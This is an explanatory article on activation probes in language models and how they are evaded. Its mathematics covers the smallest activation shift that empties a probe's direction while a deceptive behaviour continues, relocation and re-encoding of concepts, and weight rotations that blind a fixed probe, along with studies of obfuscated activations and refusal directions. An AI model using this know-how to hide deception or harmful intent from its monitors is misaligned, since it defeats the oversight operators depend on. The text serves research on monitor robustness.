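# What changes inside a language model when an activation probe is evaded

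## What does it mean to evade an activation probe?

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and scores how strongly a concept is present there. The concept might be deception, a request for help with a cyberattack, or anything else for which someone can collect labelled examples. Most other monitors examine a model's input and output text, but a probe examines the numbers the model computes in between, so it can in principle detect something that never appears in the text. Google DeepMind now uses probes in the public versions of Gemini to catch cyberattack requests, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI serves its GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra models with "activation classifiers" that can stop an unsafe answer during generation.

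A probe is evaded when its score drops below the alarm level while the behavior it should detect continues. Evasion doesn't have to be intentional, because ordinary training can change activations as a side effect so that the probe no longer detects the behavior. If the score drops because the model has stopped misbehaving, the probe has not been evaded, though the operator may see the same score.

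### What a probe reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the vectors, which training has tuned. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, written h. A conversation of 500 tokens in a model with 80 layers therefore produces 40,000 activations. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model that Wu and Wei (2026) examined in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, each activation has 3,584 numbers.

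Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds it on. If e is the vector a token starts with and o₁, o₂ and so on are the outputs of the layers, the activation after layer k is

h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₖ

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, but any later layer can use what an earlier layer adds. A component is a writer when it adds information to the stream and a reader when it takes information from it. Whatever a writer adds stays there unless a later component cancels it by adding the negative. Each layer also has an attention part, which copies information from one token's stream to another's, so a fact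 the model computes at one word can appear in the stream several words later.

A single number in h usually means nothing by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. Information is stored in directions, which are particular mixtures of the numbers, and different components can use different small sets of directions (subspaces) without interfering with one another.

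A linear probe picks out one such direction. Its score is

w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where w, the probe direction, holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. To train it, researchers collect activations from texts with the concept and texts without it, and let a computer adjust w and b until the two groups score as differently as possible. The usual method is logistic regression, which also squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1 so that it resembles a probability. The model has computed h anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put the saving at about a million-fold against medium-sized language models doing the same monitoring job about equally well.

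Probes take little compute, but they may read only a small part of the network's activations. McKenzie and colleagues read only layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, chosen because probes did well around there on their training data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) distinguishes two ways to enlarge a probe. Adding capacity means using more parameters, which can let the probe pick up patterns that no weighted sum captures. Increasing its input span means reading more layers and tokens. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Wu and Wei's probe for a single token at a single layer has 3,584 weights, and their probe for every token at every layer has 100,352. Information outside a probe's input span cannot affect its score, however clearly the network represents it there.

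### From scores to an alarm

A probe that runs on every token gives a text hundreds of scores, and the operator wants one verdict. The rule that combines them is the aggregation. Suppose four tokens score 0, 0, 4 and 0. Mean aggregation gives 1 and maximum aggregation gives 4. Attention aggregation learns how much each token should count. It has one direction, q, for the weights and another, v, for the values, and for a text of n tokens it computes

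score = a₁(v·h at token 1) + … + aₙ(v·h at token n)

where each weight a is exp(q·h) at that token divided by the sum of exp(q·h) over all tokens, so that the weights add up to 1. If the values are again 0, 0, 4 and 0 and the third token gets a weight of 0.7, the text scores 2.8.

None of these rules is best for every task. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean and attention rules beat the maximum at detecting "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could do real harm, probably because the stakes tend to depend on the whole conversation. The maximum works better for detecting a few harmful lines in a very long prompt, because averaging dilutes the signal. Kramár and colleagues replaced the attention weighting with a maximum for that reason. But one stray token can set off the maximum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*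 by averaging scores over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens when they train their probe.

Finally, the probe needs a threshold for flagging texts. The operator runs the probe on texts known to be harmless and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, often 1%, score above it. That share is the false positive rate. Recall is the share of true cases that score above the same threshold. Recall figures mean little without the false positive rate, because flagging every text gives a recall of 100%.

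At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language model they compared it with. The probe missed more than half the cases in an ordinary test, where nothing had pushed the model to avoid detection. A missed case is therefore weak evidence of evasion, and a fall in the same probe's recall after the model or its inputs change is better evidence. Whether a probe catches a case also depends on its threshold. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a linear probe screens all exchanges and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier that takes more compute. Because a flag at the first stage leads only to a closer look, that stage can use a low threshold and may well catch activations that a stricter one would miss.

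### Obfuscated activations

The term "obfuscated activation" comes from *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, in which Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can carry out harmful behaviour through internal states that look inconspicuous. An activation is obfuscated if a monitor gives it a low score even though the concept the monitor should detect is present. The definition is relative to a monitor, so one probe can detect an activation that is obfuscated for another.

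The difficult part of showing that a model evaded a probe is establishing that the concept is present, which requires evidence that doesn't come from the probe. A low score could mean either that the model evaded the probe or that the concept is absent, and the score alone can't distinguish the two.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) give two examples of such evidence in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They tested honesty probes on MASK, a benchmark in which the model answers a factual question phrased in several neutral ways and then answers it again under pressure, for instance from a boss who insists on the wrong date. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure. A false answer under pressure then counts as dishonest because it contradicts the model's own earlier answer, regardless of the probe's score. For a second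 task, spam detection, they asked the model whether a message was spam and compared the strength of its "Yes" with that of its "No". They concede that their permissive cutoff let in cases where the model was close to guessing.

A label based only on the text is weaker. Wu and Wei built a truth-judgement task from pairs of statements, such as one saying that a man served in the United States Army and another saying that he served in the Marine Corps. If a model never learned where he served, its activations may not mark either statement as false, so a probe could miss the false one because there was nothing to detect. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Larger models have presumably learned more of the facts, and the probe made fewer errors on them. With a million training labels, the chance that the all-layer probe ranked a random true statement and a random false one in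 the wrong order fell from 18% on a model with half a billion parameters to 5.6% on one with 72 billion.

### An example with three numbers

A toy example helps separate the possible causes of a low score. An invented network has activations made up of three numbers, h = (h₁, h₂, h₃), which equal (2, 1, 0) when the concept is present and (0, 0, 0) when it is absent. The probe measures h₁ and raises an alarm when it exceeds 1. The behaviour, say a deceptive reply, occurs when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.5. At the start, when the concept is present, h₁ is 2 and h₁ + h₂ is 3, so the alarm and the behaviour occur together.

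The probe and the behaviour nonetheless depend on different directions, (1, 0, 0) for the probe and (1, 1, 0) for the behaviour. This could not have been learned from the training data, because h₁ alone separates the two cases perfectly, and so do h₂ alone and the direction (2, 1, 0). That last direction comes from subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. (Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses this subtraction method in its probes for agents that game the measure of success instead of doing the task.) Labelled examples can show which directions correlate with a concept, but not which of them the network uses.

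Now suppose that the model changes and the probe's score falls below 1. There are five candidate explanations:

- In a subspace shift, the activation changes along only a few directions, for example from (2, 1, 0) to (0.5, 2, 0), so that the probe gets 0.5 while the sum of 2.5 still produces the behaviour.
- In relocation, the layer and token that the probe reads hold (0, 0, 0), while (2, 1, 0) sits at another layer or token, where the rest of the network can still use it.
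- In nonlinear re-encoding, the concept appears as either 2 or −2 in h₃, with zeros elsewhere, and a later layer adds the size of that number, without its sign, to h₂, which brings the sum to 2.
- In a behaviour change, the model drops the behaviour, weakens it or expresses it in different text, as when h shrinks to (0.8, 0.4, 0) and the sum of 1.2 no longer produces a deceptive reply.
- With an outdated probe, later training for some unrelated purpose has rearranged the network's representations, so that the concept now gives (0, 2, 1) and the probe reads a number that no longer carries it.

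In the behaviour change shown here, the low score is correct, so the probe does not need repair. A subspace shift and an outdated probe can leave exactly the same vector, but they differ in whether anything in training put pressure on the probe's score. Relocation and nonlinear re-encoding depend on the probe as well as the network, since a probe with a wider input span might have caught the relocated concept and one with more capacity might have caught the re-encoded one.

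These causes can also occur together. Suppose a model used to give deceptive replies to 100 prompts, and the probe flagged every one. After further training, the model answers 50 of the prompts honestly and still deceives on the other 50, with the activation (0.5, 2, 0). The probe now flags none of the 100. It has missed 50 deceptive replies, but getting that count requires labeling the new replies. Reusing the old labels would give 100 misses, and assuming that the model always answers honestly now would give zero. Finding out what happened in those 50 cases requires work on the network itself, such as training a new probe on the changed model or editing an activation to see whether the reply changes.

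## Why can a behaviour survive when the direction a probe reads is emptied?

Training a probe finds a direction that correlates with a concept. The model's weights determine which directions its later layers read, and running a probe does not change them. In the invented network with three numbers, the probe reads h₁, but the behaviour depends on h₁ + h₂. Moving the activation from (2, 1, 0) to (0, 3, 0) empties the probe direction, so the probe's score falls from 2 to 0. The sum stays at 3, so the model still produces the same deceptive reply.

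The shift here, (−2, 2, 0), works because it subtracts 2 from a number that both the probe and the behaviour use and adds 2 to a number that only the behaviour uses. Whether a real network has a similar shift, and how large it must be, depends mainly on the angle between the direction the probe reads and the directions the later layers read.

### The smallest shift that hides a concept

Let δ be the shift, w the probe direction and u the direction that a later component reads, so that the component receives u·h. For the score to fall by m while the component notices nothing, δ has to meet two conditions:

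w·δ = −m

u·δ = 0

Many shifts meet both. The shortest one matters most, because a short shift disturbs the rest of the network least. To find it, split w into a part along u and a part at right angles to u, and call the second part w⊥. If θ is the angle between w and u, then w⊥ has length ‖w‖ sin θ, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Since u·δ = 0, the shift lies at right angles to u, so the part of w along u adds nothing to w·δ and only w⊥ counts. A shift of a given length lowers the score most when it points straight against w⊥, and the score then falls by ‖δ‖ times ‖w‖ sin θ. Setting that product equal to m gives

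smallest ‖δ‖ = m / (‖w‖ sin θ)

In the example, w is (1, 0, 0) and u is (1, 1, 0), which are 45 degrees apart. The sine of 45 degrees is 0.707, so lowering the score by 1 while preserving the behaviour takes a shift of length 1/0.707, or 1.41. This shift is (−1, 1, 0), and doubling it gives the (−2, 2, 0) used above. It is 41% longer than (−1, 0, 0), which would lower the score by the same amount if the behaviour didn't need to be preserved.

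When w and u are at 90 degrees, a shift that changes the probe's score without changing u·h can be as short as the direct shift along w. At 10 degrees it has to be 5.8 times as long, and at 1 degree 57 times. At zero degrees w is a multiple of u, so no shift can change the score without changing u·h. In practice the limit comes at a larger angle, because a very long shift would move the activation far from anything the later layers handled in training.

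The second condition is stricter than necessary, because the behaviour only requires the sum to stay above 1.5. Suppose the operator learns that the behaviour depends on (1, 1, 0) and installs a probe that reads exactly that direction, with an alarm above 2. An activation of (1, 0.8, 0) gives a reading of 1.8, so it produces a deceptive reply without setting off the alarm. Even a probe that reads the right direction needs a threshold no higher than the point where the behaviour starts, and lowering the threshold usually causes more false alarms.

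With several readers, a shift must leave each one's reading unchanged, and θ becomes the angle between w and the closest weighted sum of the readers. Suppose the toy network has a second reader, (0, 1, 1). The shortest shift that lowers the score by 1 is then (−1, 1, −1), with a length of 1.73. If the second reader is (1, −1, 0) instead, no shift works, even though each reader is 45 degrees from the probe. The two readers add up to (2, 0, 0), which is twice the probe direction, so a shift that leaves both readings unchanged can't change the score.

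Real activations leave much more room. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, an activation has 3,584 numbers. If its readers pointed in random directions, 1,000 of them would lengthen the smallest shift by only about 18%, and it would take some 3,000 to make it two and a half times as long. Actual readers aren't random, and a layer's feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time, usually contains several times more of them than an activation has numbers, so no shift can leave every reader exactly as it was. But many of these readers pass their result through a function that turns negative numbers into roughly zero, so a small change often makes no difference. Others have nothing to do with the behaviour. The room for a shift therefore depends on which readers the behaviour relies on and how much each can change without disrupting it.

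### When the weights change as well

The formula treats u as fixed, which is correct when only the input changes, as when a user rewords a request. The weights then stay the same, so the existing readers constrain every shift. The writers also stay the same, so some shifts that the formula allows may be impossible to produce with any text. Training removes both constraints because it can change the component that writes the concept and the component that reads it at the same time, which moves the information to a new direction without losing it.

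The rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe, of the whole residual stream and everything that reads from or writes to it, shows how much freedom this gives. Let R be a quarter turn that sends (h₁, h₂, h₃) to (−h₃, h₂, h₁). Apply it to the vector each token starts with and to everything the layers write. The residual stream is a sum, so h becomes Rh. Then turn every reader u in the same way. Rotating two vectors together changes neither their lengths nor the angle between them, so

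(Ru)·(Rh) = u·h

and every component receives what it received before. The activation (2, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 2), the reader (1, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 1), and the sum is still 3. The old probe reads the first number and gets 0. The same thing works when the probe and the reader share a direction, which was the impossible case with fixed weights: a reader of (1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, 1) and still gets 2.

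To lower a probe's score, ordinary training would only have to change the components that write and read one concept, so there is no reason to expect it to rotate the whole network. Measuring the actual shifts would show how much of the available freedom training uses.

A transformer usually normalises the residual stream before a block reads it, and this step can make a rotation change the output. A common method, RMSNorm, divides h by its length (up to a constant), which a rotation doesn't affect, but then multiplies each number by its own learned scale. *QuaRot* (2024) first moves these scales into the neighbouring weight matrices, after which the rotation leaves the output unchanged. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of all the numbers in h. This treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from the others, so an arbitrary rotation changes the result, though *Output-aware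 Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a network can be rewritten in an equivalent RMSNorm form.

Normalisation also affects the minimum shift with fixed weights. The activation (2, 1, 0) has length 2.24, so after division by its length the reader gets 3/2.24, or 1.34. For (0, 3, 0) it gets 3/3, or 1. The formula doesn't account for this drop of a quarter, and no shift in this small network can reverse it while h₁ is zero, because the normalised sum then can't exceed 1. In an activation with thousands of numbers, most of the length comes from unrelated information, so a modest shift barely changes the length.

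### Why probes miss the causal direction

This matters only if probes read directions other than the ones the model uses. One reason to expect this is that a probe can use any feature that correlates with the concept to improve its predictions. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can put weight on correlated features even when the concept's own features are enough to classify every example correctly.

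The argument depends on the margin, the distance between a classifier's dividing line and the nearest example. Suppose z₁ is the concept's own feature and z₂ is a feature that often accompanies it. The hardest examples to classify are (1, 1) with the concept and (−1, −1) without it. In the easier examples, (3, −1) with the concept and (−3, 1) without it, the two features disagree. Reading z₁ alone classifies every example correctly with a margin of 1. Reading both features equally does so with a margin of 1.41, because including z₂ moves the hard examples further from the line and leaves the easy ones no closer than that. A method that maximises the margin will therefore pick the mixture, and logistic regression tends towards the same solution if it trains long enough on cleanly separable data. If z₂ then changes from 1 to −1 while z₁ stays at 1, the probe's score falls to zero, but a behaviour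 that depends on z₁ continues because z₁ hasn't changed.

The proof assumes that the correlated feature separates the hardest examples, so it doesn't cover every probe. Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. They trained classifiers that didn't use a given concept, then deleted, one by one, the directions that probes found for it. The deletions should have had no effect. But on pairs of sentences, where the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never", the classifiers' accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the task were correlated. So if a behaviour breaks after someone empties a probe direction, the deletion may have removed other features that the behaviour needed. If the behaviour survives, the result is more informative, because it shows that the model could produce the behaviour without that direction.

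Noise is another reason, because it can turn the best detector's direction away from the mean difference. Suppose that two numbers in an activation differ by 2 and by 1, on average, between texts with a concept and texts without it, so the mean difference is (2, 1). Among texts of the same kind, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of only 0.25. If the two vary independently, the best linear detector divides each difference by its variance and gets (0.5, 4), which is 56 degrees from the mean difference. It gives the second number eight times the weight of the first because the first is unreliable evidence. But if later layers use both numbers, changing the first still affects them, however noisy it is.

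In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a series of directions running from a detector adjusted for variance to the plain mean difference, in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured how well each direction detected truthfulness or sentiment, and how strongly the model's output changed when they added the direction to the activations (steering). Stronger steering has larger side effects, so they compared directions at strengths that altered the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the direction that detected best. The best direction for steering varied with the layer and the texts, and the result covers detectors computed from a formula, not probes trained step by step.

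For small shifts in h, all the later layers together behave like a single reader. Its direction is the gradient of the output with respect to h, which lists how much the output changes when each number in h changes a little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies this idea to features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation as a mixture of a few active features. It ranks the features by how closely they match the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. Changing the features that only the probe relied on altered the probe's score but not the behaviour, as the shift does in the toy network. A subset of shared features affected both the score and the behaviour.

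Those shared features suggest how to build a probe that is harder to evade. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the largest effect on later layers. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering along the probe directions worked substantially better, particularly in early and middle layers. According to the formula, such a probe should leave less room for a shift with fixed weights, though better steering is only indirect evidence of that.

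*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to use the measured angle between a probe direction and a steering direction as θ. The researchers asked Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe distinguished real from invented places perfectly from layer 5 onwards, yet its direction was close to perpendicular to the one that made the model decline to answer. Two directions that both detected invented names almost perfectly were 83 degrees apart, so training a probe could produce any of many different directions. Directions built separately for detecting and controlling the format of the model's output were also nearly perpendicular, even though that behaviour was easy to steer. The researchers concluded that the angle doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

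In the toy network, adding 1 to either h₁ or h₂ raises the sum by 1. These two pushes are perpendicular, but both work through the same reader, (1, 1, 0). A steering direction is added to the stream, whereas θ in the formula depends on the direction in which a component reads the stream. An angle of 83 degrees between a probe and one successful push therefore does not determine θ.

### One refusal direction or several?

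Researchers have studied the causal directions of refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests, more closely than those of most other behaviours. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At every layer and at several tokens, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, then kept the resulting direction with the strongest effect on refusal. The models largely stopped refusing when the researchers set the activations' component along this direction to zero throughout the network. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga.

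Emptying the direction a probe reads would end the behaviour if later layers read the behaviour only along that direction. The experiment showed that one direction is enough to control refusal, but it left open whether other directions can control it too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for more directions that increase refusal when added and reduce it when removed. They found cones of such directions, each made up of a few perpendicular directions and every mixture of them with positive amounts. Every mixture has both effects. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions, and the larger Qwen models appeared to support more dimensions than the smaller ones.

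A single mechanism for refusing can produce a cone, so a cone doesn't prove that a model has several. For example, a mechanism that reads (1, 1, 0) responds to the sum of an activation's first two numbers. Adding any positive mixture of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) raises that sum, which gives a two-dimensional cone. If the activation is (1, 1, 0), setting either of the first two numbers to zero lowers the sum from 2 to 1 and stops the behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues saw a related problem in their own data, where removing one refusal direction also made the activations in later layers line up less with another, although the two directions were perpendicular.

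They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this test and still influenced refusal far more than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together weakened refusal further, which is hard to explain with a single mechanism, though the added effect shrank after the fourth. Each additional direction they found also had less effect than the ones before it, so the number of such directions may be limited. They caution that they optimised all the directions for the same target answers and that other regions of the activation space might also control refusal.

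*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or because the model lacks an ability, and found that they pointed different ways. Yet steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all the kinds share a core of features, while other features are specific to each kind and shape the style of the refusal. A probe trained on one kind could mostly read the features specific to that kind, and so lose its signal when they change, even if the shared core is intact.

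A model can also keep representing a concept after the related behaviour stops. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. In some cases a model stopped refusing while its activations still marked the request as harmful. A probe trained on harmfulness would still work in those cases, but one trained on refusal would not.

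### How much room the readers leave

Bailey and colleagues retrained a harmfulness monitor on earlier obfuscated activations for more than 70 rounds, and it still missed new ones. This makes it unlikely that the model can represent harmfulness in only a handful of ways. It doesn't show that the number of ways is unlimited, and they say the process might eventually converge. Activations in the model they used, Llama-3-8B, have 4,096 dimensions, so even if every round had blocked one direction at each layer, 70 rounds would have covered less than 2% of the dimensions.

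Bailey and colleagues found that a different model, Gemma 2 2B, did worse on a harder task, writing SQL database queries. Fewer of its queries were correct when its activations evaded monitors on more layers, a loss they call an "obfuscation tax". The geometry may explain why extra monitoring would have this effect. If a second probe in the toy network reads h₂, lowering both scores requires lowering both h₁ and h₂, which also lowers their sum. Each additional probe removes some of the directions in which a shift could compensate. A correct query probably also depends on many readers receiving accurate values, whereas a simple yes-or-no behaviour only needs to stay on the right side of a threshold. If so, evasion should do the most harm to behaviours that take skill, but one task is weak evidence for a general rule.

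Bailey and colleagues also searched for activations that were almost perpendicular to the normal ones but preserved the model's output, and they found none. They call this negative result tentative because a better search might succeed. It fits the idea that the components that read an activation in a fixed network together constrain most of it, so it can shift only a limited amount without changing the output.

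The search left the model's weights unchanged, so its result is little evidence about a model that is trained further. If the numbers in an activation are grouped in pairs and each pair (a, b) is replaced with (−b, a), the new activation is perpendicular to the old one, since a·(−b) + b·a = 0. If all the weights that write or read activations are rotated to match, and the normalisation scales have already been folded into the weights, the model produces the same output as before. The old probe would be useless on this model, but a new linear probe trained on its activations would do as well as the old one did originally.

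## What does a shift within a low-dimensional subspace look like?

The toy network evades its probe with a shift of (−2, 2, 0), which changes two numbers and leaves the third alone. A real activation has thousands of numbers, and almost all of them change a little whenever anything does. To find out whether a shift is confined to a few directions, researchers run a model on the same text under two conditions, one in which it evades the probe and one in which it doesn't, and subtract the activations at each layer and token:

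Δh = h (evading) − h (ordinary)

The two runs must use the same text and the same weights. If the texts differ, Δh also includes the effect of the different words, which can be much larger than anything related to the probe. If the weights differ, Δh can be large even when behaviour is unchanged, as with the rotation in the previous section, which gives a Δh of (−2, 0, 2). Even with matched texts and weights, almost any change in the conditions moves the activations somewhat, so the measurement also needs a control run with a comparable change unrelated to the probed concept.

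### Measuring a shift

The constant b cancels in the subtraction, so the probe's score changes by exactly w·Δh. Dividing this by ‖w‖ gives the shift's projection on the probe direction, or how far the activation moved along it. The toy shift has a projection of −2 and a total length of 2.83, so its cosine with the probe direction is −0.71. In a real network, much smaller cosines can be meaningful. With 3,584 dimensions, a random shift typically has a cosine of about ±0.017 with any given direction. A cosine of −0.1 would be about six times that size, even though 99% of the shift's squared length would lie in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

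The length ‖Δh‖ at each layer shows where in the network the change happens. The residual stream usually grows as layers add their outputs, which can make raw lengths misleading, so researchers divide ‖Δh‖ by the average length of an activation at that layer. A shift of length 5 is then 10% where activations average 50 in length, and 2.5% where they average 200. A shift can therefore seem to fade in later layers even though no component has removed any of it.

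The rank of a set of shifts is the number of independent directions needed to build all of them. The shifts (−2, 2, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (−3, 3, 0) are multiples of one vector, so their rank is 1. Adding the shift (0, −1, 1) would raise the rank to 2. Measured shifts differ slightly in every direction, so their exact rank is too high to be useful. Researchers instead count the directions that account for most of the variation, usually with principal component analysis.

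### What a component count can miss

Principal component analysis first subtracts the average activation from every activation, a step known as centring. It then finds the direction along which the centred activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that has the most remaining variance, and so on. If the variances along these components are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, the number of components needed for 90% of the variance is the smallest k for which

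λ₁ + … + λₖ ≥ 0.9 × (sum of all the variances)

With variances of 6, 2.5, 1 and 0.5, two components cover 85% and three cover 95%, so k is 3.

Because of the centring, a shift that is the same for every example has no effect on this count. Adding a constant vector c to every activation also adds c to their average, h̄, and the two cancel:

(h + c) − (h̄ + c) = h − h̄

The activations (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2) average (3, 1, 1). Adding (−2, 2, 0) to each gives (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 2), which average (1, 3, 1). Both pairs differ from their average by (−1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 1), so the variance is the same, but the toy probe's scores drop by 2. A model could therefore evade a probe by adding one fixed vector, without changing the component count. Centring the shifts before analysing them would also remove this vector, so a measurement of rank should either skip the centring or report the mean shift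 separately.

If the count does change, the shift must vary between examples, but we can't tell from the count how it varies. Suppose activations vary independently along 100 directions, each with a variance of 1, so it takes 90 components to cover 90% of the variance. Two different shifts could each reduce that count to ten. The first shrinks each activation's deviation from the average tenfold along 90 of the directions, which lowers their variance to 0.01 and leaves the remaining ten with 92% of the total. The second stretches the deviations tenfold along ten directions, which raises their variance to 100 and also gives those ten 92% of the total.

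| Change to the activations | Rank of the shift | Total variance | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| The same vector added to all | 1 | 100 | 90 |
| Deviations shrink tenfold along 90 directions | 90 | 10.9 | 10 |
| Deviations grow tenfold along 10 directions | 10 | 1,090 | 10 |

The rank-1 shift leaves the dimension count at 90, and the rank-90 shift cuts it to 10. Evidence that a shift has low rank is therefore not evidence that the shifted activations occupy fewer dimensions, or vice versa.

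People also tend to confuse these with a third claim, that the shift opposes the probe direction. A linear probe's average score changes by w·Δh averaged over the examples, so any shift that lowers the average score must point against w on average, regardless of its rank or its effect on the variance. If the average score is known to have fallen, the sign of the average projection onto w at the probed layer adds no information, but its size relative to the rest of the shift can still be informative.

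### The measurements in Neural Chameleons

*Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) measured this shift in Gemma 2 9B, with a probe at layer 12. At that layer, 11 components explained 90% of the variance in activations from evasive runs, compared with 39 for ordinary activations. Relative to the usual length of an activation, the shift was largest around the probed layer, where the mean shift pointed against the direction of a harmfulness probe.

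The paper calls this a low-rank manipulation, but its component analysis covered the two sets of activations, not the shifts between them. If the two sets come from matched examples, a single constant vector can't fully explain the drop from 39 to 11, because adding it to every activation would have left the count at 39. The variance could have grown in a few directions or shrunk in many, and in the second case the shift could have a high rank. Comparing the total variance of the two sets would help separate these possibilities, and a component analysis of the shifts would measure their rank directly.

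Even the ordinary count of 39 is only about 1% of the 3,584 dimensions in that model's activations. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) describes how language models use their activation space unevenly, and how a few dimensions with large magnitudes capture information about particular domains. One such dimension can sharply lower the count. In the example with 100 directions, raising the variance of one direction from 1 to 900 cuts the count from 90 to 1, although the other 99 vary as much as before. A lower count therefore doesn't prove that the activations have lost information.

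McGuinness and colleagues included a control condition tied to an unrelated concept, and it had little effect on the projection onto the harmfulness direction. They reported no such control for the component count, so some of the drop to 11 could come from the change in conditions rather than from evasion, if that change made the activations of different texts more alike. The number of examples also limits the count. Twelve activations can differ from their average in at most 11 independent directions, so 11 components would cover all their variance in any model.

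### Silencing one probe or removing the concept

A concept can still be easy to detect after one probe's score drops. In the toy network, the shifts (−2, 2, 0) and (−2, −1, 0) both have rank 1 and lower the probe's score from 2 to 0. The first shift moves the activation to (0, 3, 0), which is further from the concept-free (0, 0, 0) than the original was, and a new probe could easily detect the concept from h₂. The second moves it to (0, 0, 0), where no probe could detect the concept and the network no longer gives the deceptive reply.

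Two methods for deleting a concept from a network's representations show how far apart these outcomes can be in real data. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, which gives a direction w.
2. Delete the part of every activation that lies along w, by replacing h with h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)w. The classifier now gives every example the same score.
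3. Train a new classifier on the result. If it does no better than always guessing the most common label, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the new direction.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word vectors, lists of numbers that represent single words. A linear classifier could tell male-associated words from female-associated ones with 100% accuracy, and 35 rounds of the method lowered that to 49.3%. Ten rounds lowered it to 54.4%, while deleting ten directions that people had chosen, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left it at 80.7%. They concluded that the information about gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions.

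But the number of rounds depends on the classifiers as well as the representation. In the toy network, if the first classifier reads (1, 0, 0), deleting that direction turns (2, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 0), so a second round has to delete h₂. If the first classifier reads (2, 1, 0) instead, one round is enough.

Changing activations along one direction is enough to stop linear classifiers from detecting any concept that is either present or absent. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same with and without the concept. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activation. Under the usual convex measures of error, replacing every output in a group with the group's average output never increases the expected error. If both groups have the same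 average activation, this replacement gives every example the same output, so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess.

Erasing the concept linearly therefore means removing δ, the difference between the two averages. Of all the linear edits that do this, LEACE makes the smallest average change to the activations, in three steps:

1. Centre the activations and rescale them so that they vary equally in every direction, without correlations (whitening).
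2. Delete the direction of the mean difference in the rescaled space.
3. Undo the rescaling.

For a concept that is either present or absent, the three steps reduce to

new h = h − [d·(h − h̄) / (d·δ)] δ

where d is the best linear detector, adjusted for variance. The activation moves along the mean difference, by an amount that depends on the detector's reading.

The earlier example with noise shows how this differs from deleting a probe direction. The mean difference was (2, 1), the variances within each group were 4 and 0.25, and the best detector was (0.5, 4), so d·δ is 5. If half the texts contain the concept, their average lies (1, 0.5) from the overall average. The detector's score for that offset is 2.5, half of 5, so LEACE subtracts half of (2, 1), which moves the group's average onto the overall one. The other group's average moves to the same point. Deleting the detector's own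 direction, as one round of nullspace projection would, only reduces the distance between the two averages from 2.24 to 1.86. If both numbers follow bell curves within each group, the detector was right 87% of the time before the deletion. Afterwards it gives every text the same score, but a new detector would still be right 68% of the time.

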